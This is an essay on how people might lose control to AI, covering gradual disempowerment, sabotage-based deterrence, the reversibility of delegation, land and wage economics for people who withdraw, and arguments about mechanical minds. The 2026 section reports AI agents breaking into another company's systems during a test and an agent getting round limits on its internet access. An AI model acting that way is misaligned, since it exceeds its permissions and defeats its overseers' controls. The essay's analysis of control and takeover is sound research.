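People might lose control through competition even if no company or country ever wins the race. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending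 makes up about 70% of the economy.

The process begins when firms replace workers with AI because it is easy to copy, cheaper than human labour, and less heavily taxed and regulated. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so skills decline even before the machines arrive. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and producers have less reason to supply what people want.

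Governments then come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and the rest from taxes on AI profits. A general strike that stopped people's taxes would cost it 80% of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it only 20%, and the government could more easily ignore it. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would need fewer of them.

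Harmful ideas in a culture have always needed people to spread them, which limited how much they could harm those people. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves without that limit. People who avoided AI would also find it harder to take part in public life as more conversation and entertainment passed through it.

Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did. If people who have lost their wages are supported by the state, they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable but have little say, and a worse one, in which they cannot obtain necessities.

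Kaczynski's dependence argument says that people lose control because they cannot do without machines, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes the loss to institutions no longer needing people. A household that had kept every traditional skill would avoid the dependence Kaczynski describes, but its government might still stop listening to it.

One objection is that people would notice and organise to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and states would have reasons to discourage them and growing power to do so. Another objection is that governments, markets and culture keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these systems can influence each other in ways that harm people as easily as help them, so a system that has stopped serving people can corrupt the others.

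Those replies show only that the checks might fail. The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from states that live on oil revenue, some of which tax their citizens little and rarely listen to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tried democracy without such workers. That is true, but it also means that nobody has seen a democracy fail because the state no longer needed workers.

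They do suggest ways to tell whether the process has begun. Statisticians could record AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A steep fall in labour's share of income, which has long been stable, would be an early warning. If that share holds up while AI spreads, the economic part of the argument will look weaker.

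### Entanglement and deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs an AI safety research centre, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale AI. Its account of how people could lose control of AI is close to the dependence argument. AI first writes emails, then runs departments and supply chains. The pace of business rises until only more AI can keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm.

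But people depend on the grid, as a town depends on its reservoir, without having lost control of it, since engineers still run it and regulators still set its rules. The argument therefore works only if, as it also claims, people will no longer understand the systems or have the skill to direct them. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that an army without AI would be outmatched. A government might accept a somewhat poorer economy but not a weaker army.

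They think a voluntary halt would fail for the same reason. Its supporters hope major powers would stop once tests revealed dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Officials might also accept a high risk of disaster to avoid falling behind. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

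Hendrycks and colleagues would rather rely on the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals could attack the project's software or, in the extreme case, its data centres. This threat lowers the reward for racing alone in the table above. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a more than one-in-four chance of it brings the expected reward below the reward of 3 for holding back, even with no shared risk.

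The calculation depends on rivals knowing when to act. In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Here a government would have to judge early, and from outside, whether a rival's project was about to become dangerous. It might miss the dangerous project, or bomb a harmless data centre and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear warnings, more openness about data centres and building them far from cities. Those measures would reduce the danger, but they require some of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace.

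Their plan is meant to deter a sudden bid for dominance, but they also want states to strengthen their economies and armies with AI, which by their own account is how people become entangled. They want people to keep meaningful control of military command, and they want the law to restrain AI agents. Those limits would have to survive the long series of small, sensible-looking decisions that they describe.

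### Whether delegation can be reversed

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both describe a loss of control that would be very hard to undo. Evidence that people are handing over decisions does not show that they could never take them back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (8 October 2026) stress this distinction and argue that even a long failure to recover would not prove that recovery was impossible. Someone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what removed every realistic way of reversing it.

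They propose testing whether people can reverse delegation in practice, not merely whether they keep a formal right to end it. People must be able to see what the system is doing, find the parts that matter and shut them off, and someone must have the authority to order a shutdown. Essential work must be able to continue by means that don't depend on the system being replaced. Extra copies of the same AI might keep a service running, but they would make the AI harder to stop if it was the problem.

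Sienicki and Sienicki offer no measurements or pass mark for this conceptual test, but anyone can apply it. The Amish pass easily for transport because they use the backup every day. A pension office fails if its managers can legally switch off the AI but have no clerks who could then pay everyone on time.

A country would have to test one service at a time, since it could hardly switch off its banks, hospitals and power stations together. It would also need to know whether several services relied on the same supplier. A hospital and an ambulance service might each have a sound plan for losing their AI and still fail together if both plans relied on the same telephone network.

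### Restraint in 2026

In 2026, several events tested whether AI companies and governments would hold back. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly what one would expect from the table, where a company that holds back while others race gets the worst result. Anthropic may also have had ordinary commercial reasons, which would be hard to distinguish from the pressure of the race.

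In July, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* also called for a slowdown. A letter can't stop anyone from racing, but it can make each company more confident that the others would hold back too. That confidence is the *p* in the calculation above. The effect is likely to be small unless the companies can check whether the others are holding back.

Companies did stop some work that summer. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

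The pauses show that a competitor can stop, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would give up a profitable technology for good. They mostly affected the training and testing of unreleased models. Hospitals, banks and software firms could keep using the AI they had already bought, so the pauses hardly tested whether society could do without it. They were closer to Joy's relinquishment, though much shorter and easier to reverse.

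The American government was less willing to slow down. At his September meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A company that wanted to hold back therefore could not count on a federal rule to restrain its competitors.

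The two presidents did agree to a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage commits either side to hold back on AI or to let the other inspect its work.

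On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. He also said Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

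An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, especially if governments come to rely on threats of sabotage and one has to decide whether a failed data centre was an accident or an attack. Shared testing methods might eventually help each side check what the other has built, but they cover only the models a government chooses to discuss. An agreement to hold back development would also require each government to know what the other was building in secret.

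## Whether people who withdraw could keep land, energy and income

If governments cannot agree to hold back, a smaller group might still withdraw while machines do most of the work elsewhere. It would need land for food, energy for heat and tools, and some income to buy what it couldn't make. Hans Moravec's argument implies that the group would lose all three, because industries could far outbid it.

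### Moravec's marsupials

In the passage Joy quotes, Moravec writes that South America was populated by marsupials until the Isthmus of Panama rose. Within a few thousand years, he says, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of them.

The fossils don't fit this account well. Many of South America's native mammals were placentals too, including sloths, armadillos and hoofed animals. Most geologists think the land bridge was complete by about three million years ago, though some argue for a much earlier date, and animals crossed in both directions over millions of years. The large pouched predators seem to have mostly died out before northern cats and dogs arrived in significant numbers. *Toxodon*, a native plant-eater about the size of a rhinoceros, lived alongside northern mammals for about two million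 years and disappeared only around the end of the last ice age, after people had arrived. More than a hundred species of opossum survive, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

When mammals spread between North and South America, the northern ones did better overall. Their descendants make up about half of South America's mammal genera today, while far fewer southern mammals established themselves in the north. Palaeontologists still disagree about how much of this was due to competition and how much to changes in climate and habitat. The exchange shows that newcomers can take over much of a continent, but not that the weaker side always dies out, or does so quickly.

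The economic argument doesn't depend on the biology, and the comparison understates people's strength in one respect. Unlike opossums, people can own the things their competitors want, charge for them and pass laws about who may use them.

### Gains from trade and a wage to live on

A common reply to Moravec, based on *comparative advantage*, is that people will always have something to trade. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other goods to do it than her trading partner would, even if the partner is better at everything.

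| | Grain in a day | Or shirts in a day | Shirts given up per kilo of grain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 4 kg | 2 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 100 kg | 200 | 2 |

The machine is better at both growing grain and making shirts, but the person gives up fewer shirts for each kilogram of grain she grows. Suppose she needs 3 kg of grain a day to live. Working alone, she can grow 3 kg and make half a shirt in a day. If she instead grows 4 kg and trades 1 kg for a shirt, she has her 3 kg and a whole shirt. The machine's owner gains too, because using the machine to grow that kilogram would have meant making two fewer shirts, and the owner gave up only one.

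Her gain depends on having a field, though. If the rent rises to 3 kg a day, she is left with 1 kg. If she gives up the field and makes shirts instead, she can trade her two shirts for 2 kg. Trade still helps her, but she would starve on either amount.

Barnett (2025) also argues, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that workers can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough calories. When all workers are human, he argues, hunger limits how far wages can fall, because the workforce shrinks until pay recovers. If machines can do any job a person can, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

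### A hectare that machines want

Suppose a hectare yields crops worth 2,000 a year after all costs except rent, and a machine industry would pay 20,000 a year to use it. A tenant farmer has to leave as soon as her lease allows, because she can't match that offer. Even a rent of 2,000 would take everything she earns from the crop.

An owner pays no rent, but she may pay tax. If investors expect a 5% return, land that can earn 20,000 a year is worth 400,000. A 1% land tax would be 4,000 a year, twice the value of her crop. She can stay only if she has other money or the tax rules make an exception for her.

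A smaller gap between the industry's offer and the crop would give the same result. If *R* is the industry's offer, *C* the crop, *r* the investors' return and *t* the tax rate, the tax is *tR*/*r*. It exceeds the crop whenever *R*/*C* is greater than *r*/*t*, which is five here. Buyers who allowed for the tax would bid only about 333,000, but the tax would still be 3,333.

The owner isn't poor, because she could sell the hectare and live on 20,000 a year from the proceeds, ten times what she earned by farming. By Colburn's rule, farming is unacceptable because the tax exceeds her income from the crop, not because of the size of that offer. But if she sells, her income comes from the machine economy she wanted to leave.

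Two kinds of law could help her. Many American states already tax farmland on its value for farming. At a 5% return, a crop of 2,000 makes the hectare worth 40,000 as farmland, so the tax falls to 400 and she keeps 1,600. That does little for a tenant, whose landlord can still take the industry's offer. A rule that reserved the land for farming would protect both owner and tenant, because no industry could then bid for it. It would also cut the land's market value by 360,000, so some owners would oppose it.

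Neither law ensures that children will have enough land. A daughter who wanted an unreserved hectare of her own would have to pay 400,000, the value of 200 years of crops. A group that grew as fast as the Amish would need to double its land every twenty years.

A village that buys diesel or electricity also competes with data centres for them. If it burns its own wood or keeps horses instead, it needs more land. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials even while total output grew, so that people had plenty of entertainment but could not afford food.

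Taxes could still support people, as Moravec acknowledged. On these numbers, a 10% tax on what the industry pays for the hectare would raise 2,000 a year, enough to replace the lost crop. That would keep someone fed, but they would be living on public money rather than withdrawing to farm.

### What the economic models assume

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that computing capacity, or "compute", keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.)

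He separates work that growth requires, such as producing food and energy, from work that can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, perhaps hospitality or literature. Machines eventually take part in all the essential work. People may keep some of the other work, but no employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute needed to replace her. The machine in the table grows 25 times as much grain as the person, so a day of her field work is worth at most one twenty-fifth of a day of the machine's.

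Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because compute always has other uses and so always costs something. But labour's share of total income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy could eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would contribute 10^28, a negligible fraction of that total.

Yet he concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, and he supports this by imagining that some of them withdraw. Suppose workers each earned 2,000 a year before AGI and earn 1,500 in the machine economy. If a thousand of them left for a "no-AGI zone" and worked as they did before, the economy outside would lose 1.5 million of output, while the zone would produce 2 million. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raised total output, so average pay cannot have fallen below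 2,000.

Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if the zone needs anything scarce besides labour and compute. If each of the thousand needs a hectare for which a machine industry would pay 20,000, their leaving costs the outside economy another 20 million. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even without that, he argues, the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour.

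Some people gain, but total income can rise while others lose. Suppose a tenant used to earn 1,200 from a crop of 2,000, and the landowner took the other 800 in rent. If wages fall to 300 and rent rises to 20,000, total income grows about tenfold while the tenant loses three quarters of hers. Restrepo also compares AGI with an economy in which computers did no work, so his result does not rule out a fall from today's wages.

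Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo. They point out that his result would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job.

Barnett includes land as an input in a standard formula for output, *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*. *L* is labour, including machines that do human jobs, *K* is equipment, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The three exponents add up to 1, and each equals its input's share of income. If labour and equipment both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by 10^−*c*. If land's share is 5%, wages fall by about 11%, which better technology could easily make up for.

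The price of land matters more to people who want to withdraw. In the same calculation, rent per hectare rises almost ninefold, so a year's wages rent only a tenth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that ratio, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. A worker might therefore be able to buy more of almost everything else but lose any prospect of having a farm. The exact tenfold change depends on the formula's assumption that land's share of income stays fixed however scarce land becomes.

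Barnett thinks fast innovation could keep wages high for many years after AGI, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. Even 1% annual productivity growth would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025 he guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

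The economist Phil Trammell considers scarce resources a weak drag for now, because only a small share of output pays for them. The formula supports this view, since with a land share of 5% and no change in technology, a millionfold increase in labour and equipment would only halve wages. Much of his disagreement with Barnett is therefore about how far ahead to look.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If machines eventually master every task, wages collapse, and they may start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment. Scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse. Trammell rejects the paper's calculation of how low wages would settle. He argues that it depends on an arbitrary choice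 of which features of today's economy to hold fixed, and that another choice could give almost any answer.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, questions whether cheap machine-made goods must make land more expensive. In this model, rents rise only if people spend less in total on those goods, which leaves more money to bid for land. Suppose people have 100 to spend, put 40 into automated goods and divide the rest equally between land and everything else, so rents are 30. If the goods halve in price and people buy 50% more of them, they spend 30 on them and rents rise to 35. If they instead buy three times as many as before, they spend 60 and rents fall to 20.

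Song's result is a useful warning against assuming that rents can only go up, but it doesn't answer Moravec's argument, because people in the model bid for land they will use themselves and the automated industry needs none. The paper is also a preprint written with extensive help from AI, and according to its own statement, the proofs need a final human check.

### Whether well-paid human work could last

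Some economists expect wages to stay high even if machines can produce everything. Trammell shows this could happen if human work still added something to what machines did. The table applies three of his formulas to one unit of labour, where *K* is the amount of productive machinery.

| Productive machinery (*K*) | Wage if people and machines still complement each other a little, (√*K* + 1)² | Labour's share of income in that case | Wage if machines replace people perfectly, *K* + 1 | Wage if they do so and natural resources are limited, √(*K* + 1) |
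| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 9% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1% | 1 | 0.005 |

If machines and workers complement each other a little, the wage rises fiftyfold while labour's share of income shrinks to 1%, so a shrinking share doesn't prove that pay is falling. If machines can replace workers perfectly and resources are limited, the wage falls almost to zero. Trammell adds that wages may fall even with complementarity if investors move their money from tools that help people to machines that operate without them.

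Human work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, raises such work, the "relational sector", as a possible source of scarcity. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. Restrepo replies that enough compute could largely make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether a parent would really deny a sick child a much better doctor because it was a machine.

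His reply is stronger for medicine than for sport, because a patient wants to get well, whereas a marathon crowd doesn't want a faster robot. If customers won't accept a machine at any price, the cost of compute doesn't cap wages. But the sector could employ only as many people as its customers would pay for, and performers would still have to compete with any people who could replace them.

A group that had withdrawn might earn a good income from handmade goods. The Amish already sell furniture to outsiders, and handmade chairs might become more valuable as machine-made ones became cheaper. But the group would then depend on outside customers, and on those customers having money.

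*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a different source of work. In its model, workers whom AI replaces move into building AI. This assumes that AI still needs people to build it, and the work would be a poor fit for people who had withdrawn from AI.

Others expect people to live well without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also earn income from investments. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Trammell also expects most income to eventually come from investments or redistribution. He thinks governments might redistribute more than they do now, because taxing robots doesn't make them work less. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public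 resource and sharing its returns.

All of these depend on who owns the machines or who can tax them. People with no savings can't live on investments unless someone first gives them some. Governments would also have to replace taxes on wages. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by Anton Korinek, notes that the present tax system is designed for people with labour income. Land is an obvious alternative because nobody can move it abroad, but a higher land tax would hit self-sufficient farmers particularly hard.

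### What a self-sufficient group would need

The group would need to own its land, and to have either a tax based on the land's value for farming or a rule that kept industrial bidders out. The group should buy early, before machine industries raise the price. Common ownership could stop individual members from selling to outsiders, but it would make it harder for anyone to leave with a share.

A group that withdrew would also need its own source of energy and tools it could repair. A village smith can mend a plough but can't make a solar panel or an antibiotic. A stock of spare parts would eventually run out, so the group would have to keep trading or give up more technology than it had planned.

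People who withdraw would need exemptions from some laws. If a government required a digital identity for every land registration, a farmer without one could own a field and be unable to prove it. A legislature can make such an exception for a small group that looks after its own members, as Congress did when it excused the Amish from Social Security.

Exemptions cost everyone else money. In the example, taxing a hectare as a farm costs the public 3,600 a year in tax revenue, and keeping the machine industry off it loses 18,000 a year of net output. For a group with 10,000 hectares, that is 36 million a year in tax and 180 million in output. A rich society could afford this, and might think it worthwhile to have some people who could still farm if the machines failed. The cost would rise with every new member and every increase in what industry would pay for the land.

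The group could enforce almost none of this itself. A legislature would have to pass the exemptions, a tax office apply them, and courts and police remove anyone who took the land anyway. An army would have to keep out foreign states with machine-equipped forces. These institutions would belong to the society the group had left, and they might have less reason to protect the group if they no longer needed people's work or taxes. The group would therefore have good reason to keep its votes, its lawyers and its friends outside.

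## From a mechanical account of the mind to machines that match it

The forecasts of collapsing wages and rising rents are based on machines that can do any job a person can. Moravec and Kurzweil thought such machines were inevitable because the brain is a machine and people can copy machines. This is the step in the reductionist argument from R1 (intelligence is entirely a matter of physical parts and processes) to R2 (people can therefore build machines that do whatever a brain does).

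### Three claims about the mind

People who call the mind "mechanical" may mean any of three things.

- **The physical claim.** Nothing happens in a person's thinking beyond what happens in her body and surroundings.
- **The explanatory claim.** Someone who knew the parts of her brain and how they interact could explain her thinking.
- **The functional claim.** Something made of other materials could do what her brain does.

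The physical claim does not imply the explanatory one. The weather is physical, but forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now. Minds may be no easier to understand. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), Patricia Rich and colleagues showed that even scientists with complete, error-free data on people's behaviour would find it very hard to work out which mental processes produced that behaviour.

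Builders also don't always need to be able to explain how something works. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Neural networks are programs that adjust huge numbers of internal settings until their outputs fit a set of examples, and the engineers who now train them can explain only some of what happens inside.

R2 therefore depends mainly on the functional claim. Some functions carry over easily from one material to another. People have added numbers with fingers, beads, gears and transistors, with the same results. Digestion is different, since a computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest food.

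*Functionalism* is the view that mental states resemble sums in this respect. A state is pain, for example, because injury causes it and it causes distress and efforts to make it stop. An octopus could therefore feel pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, who developed this view in the 1960s, and Jerry Fodor used it against one kind of reductionism. They argued that if very different nervous systems can produce pain, a description of human neurons can't explain pain in general. So a person can accept the functional claim and reject the explanatory one.

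R2 requires only that machines produce the same results as people. It doesn't depend on functionalism's further claim that a machine organised in the right way would also have the same mental states. If an employer only wants a report, a writer replaced by a machine loses her wages whether or not the machine shares her mental states.

### Chalmers's argument from brain emulation

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the step to R2 more carefully than Moravec or Kurzweil had. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly how people behave.

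- **C1.** The human brain is a machine.
- **C2.** People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- **C3.** If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- **Conclusion.** Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be one, and Chalmers sees little reason to make an exception for the brain. He is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but this would threaten C1 only if a non-physical process steered the brain in a way nobody could copy. He finds little evidence of such a process, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

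C3 is almost true by definition, because he measures intelligence only by behaviour. He supports C2 by arguing that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things. "Before long" means within centuries.

C2 is the weakest premise, because something that can be simulated in principle may still take too much data or computing to simulate in practice. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took 1.4 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the same method would need some 1.7 million petabytes. Even then, the map would be static and wouldn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. Researchers had mapped the 302 neurons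 of a small worm by 1986, but decades later they still could not simulate everything the worm does.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. Prinz (2013), in a reply, thought human life might well end before anyone built such machines. The conclusion allows for that, as well as for the Erewhonians and Joy's relinquishment. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people will be able to build such machines, and they could still decide not to.

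Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution had billions of years and may have needed extraordinary luck. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion, anyone discussing the matter would live on that planet, and intelligence would seem to them to have arisen without unusual luck.

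Besides brain emulation, Chalmers mentioned three other possible routes to human-level AI: artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the whole program by hand, though he doubted that the last would work. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The most capable AI systems of 2026 were built with machine learning, without emulating a brain.

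### Moravec, Kurzweil and Harari

Moravec and Kurzweil relied more on computing speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that a computer needed about a billion instructions per second to do what the retina does. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection.

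10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The two figures differ by a factor of 200. The fastest supercomputer had passed even the higher one by 2013, but it was no closer to holding a conversation than slower machines. Chalmers had already argued that the main obstacle was software. A critic on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who agreed that intelligence comes from a physical brain, made a similar point against Chalmers, arguing that speed is not the problem because computers greatly exceed the brain's speed without being intelligent.

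Kurzweil's answer to the question of software was to copy it. He expected brain scans to map the mind synapse by synapse (junction by junction between neurons), so that engineers could reproduce it in a machine. That would bring his argument back to C2 and its costs. As The New Atlantis describes this view, a machine whose responses nobody could tell from a person's would also have as good a claim to be conscious as one's neighbour has. R2 doesn't depend on this further claim.

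The historian Yuval Noah Harari reached a similar conclusion from biology in *Homo Deus* (2016). He defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions, and he reports that biologists have come to see organisms as algorithms. For example, a baboon that sees bananas near a lion uses its feelings to weigh hunger against danger. Because a calculation gives the same result in any material, he sees no reason why organic algorithms could do things that non-organic ones never could.

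Harari's premise is stronger than C1. A planet obeys physical laws, but it doesn't follow steps to calculate its orbit, as an astronomer does. The brain might likewise be a machine in Chalmers's sense without running an algorithm. If it contained some physical process that no algorithm could reproduce, Harari would be wrong and C1 would still be true. Harari himself asks at the end of the book whether organisms really are just algorithms. He also expects machines to be intelligent without being conscious.

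Five well-known objections attack these arguments, and they differ in what they deny.

| Objection | Does it deny that machines could do what people do? | Does it deny that they would understand? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Yes, in mathematics | Yes, for ordinary computers |
| Skill and the body (Dreyfus) | Yes, for machines that follow explicit rules | Yes, for machines with no body or upbringing |
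| The Chinese room (Searle) | No | Yes, for anything that merely runs a program |
| Complex systems | Yes | Yes |
| Intractable learning | Yes, for human-like behaviour learned from examples | It leaves this open |

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system covering ordinary arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth if a program could list its axioms. For any such system *F*, he showed how to build a statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. If *F* proved *G*, *G* would be false. So if *F* proves only true statements, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true.

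The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this rules out a mechanical mind. Suppose somebody claims that a machine exactly models Lucas's mathematical reasoning. The machine corresponds to some system *F*, so it can't prove its own *G*. But Lucas can follow Gödel's argument and see that *G* is true, so the machine doesn't exactly model his reasoning. He can repeat this argument for any machine anyone proposes.

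Lucas can prove that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, he has to know that *F*, an immensely long description of his own reasoning, contains no contradiction. Expert logicians have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege began publishing his foundations for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

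Turing had already given another reply, quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009). He wrote that the argument assumes a machine that makes no errors, but "this is not a requirement for intelligence". This assumption also matters in a later argument by Savelyev (2018). In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, he uses Turing machines, the simple imaginary devices that define what a computer can do, instead of Gödel's theorem. He concludes that at least one person can't be both computable and sound, which roughly means free of certain errors. Anyone who thinks people make such errors can accept this result and still believe that a computer could match people.

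Similar limits apply to machines that do avoid errors. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted by people and human-level at reasoning all at once. Suppose, for example, that an AI always answers, never says anything false, and is allowed to answer "I don't know". A programmer writes a program that asks the AI whether the program will ever stop. If the AI answers "yes", the program runs forever, and on any other answer it stops. "Yes" and "no" would both be false, so the AI has to answer "I don't know", and the program stops. People who trust the AI's accuracy can work this out, so they can solve a problem that it can't.

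This result does not apply to an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, just as it does not apply to people. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models, accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it is a finite system of the relevant kind.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in the 1990s and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. That would defeat Harari's claim, but Chalmers replies that if the brain uses such processes, engineers might build a machine that uses them too, though it would not be an ordinary computer.

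### Skill, the body and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skill doesn't consist in following rules. How long to pause before answering someone, for example, depends on whether the conversation is at a funeral or a party, how well the speakers know each other and whether the one waiting for an answer has just looked at her phone. A programmer could write a rule for each case, but the machine would then need further rules for recognising the cases, and rules for applying those. People escape this regress, he argued, because they have bodies, grew up among other people and can see at once what matters in a situation, none of which is true of a computer.

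Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which worked in small artificial worlds and failed outside them. His argument is much weaker against neural networks, which learn patterns from examples without anyone writing the rules. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus could accept that the brain is a mechanical system of roughly this kind.

The part about bodies has held up better. In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher says that language models manipulate words skilfully but have no access to reality except through text. This is no longer strictly true of the many newer models that also take in images and operate computers. But most of the famous tests still take place on a screen, and a machine could get a perfect score without being able to mend a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar house. Moravec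 himself observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

John Searle objected in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English and a stock of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches their shapes against the rule book and passes back the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does what he does in the room.

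Searle's critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, leave the room and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it, though many people find that hard to believe.

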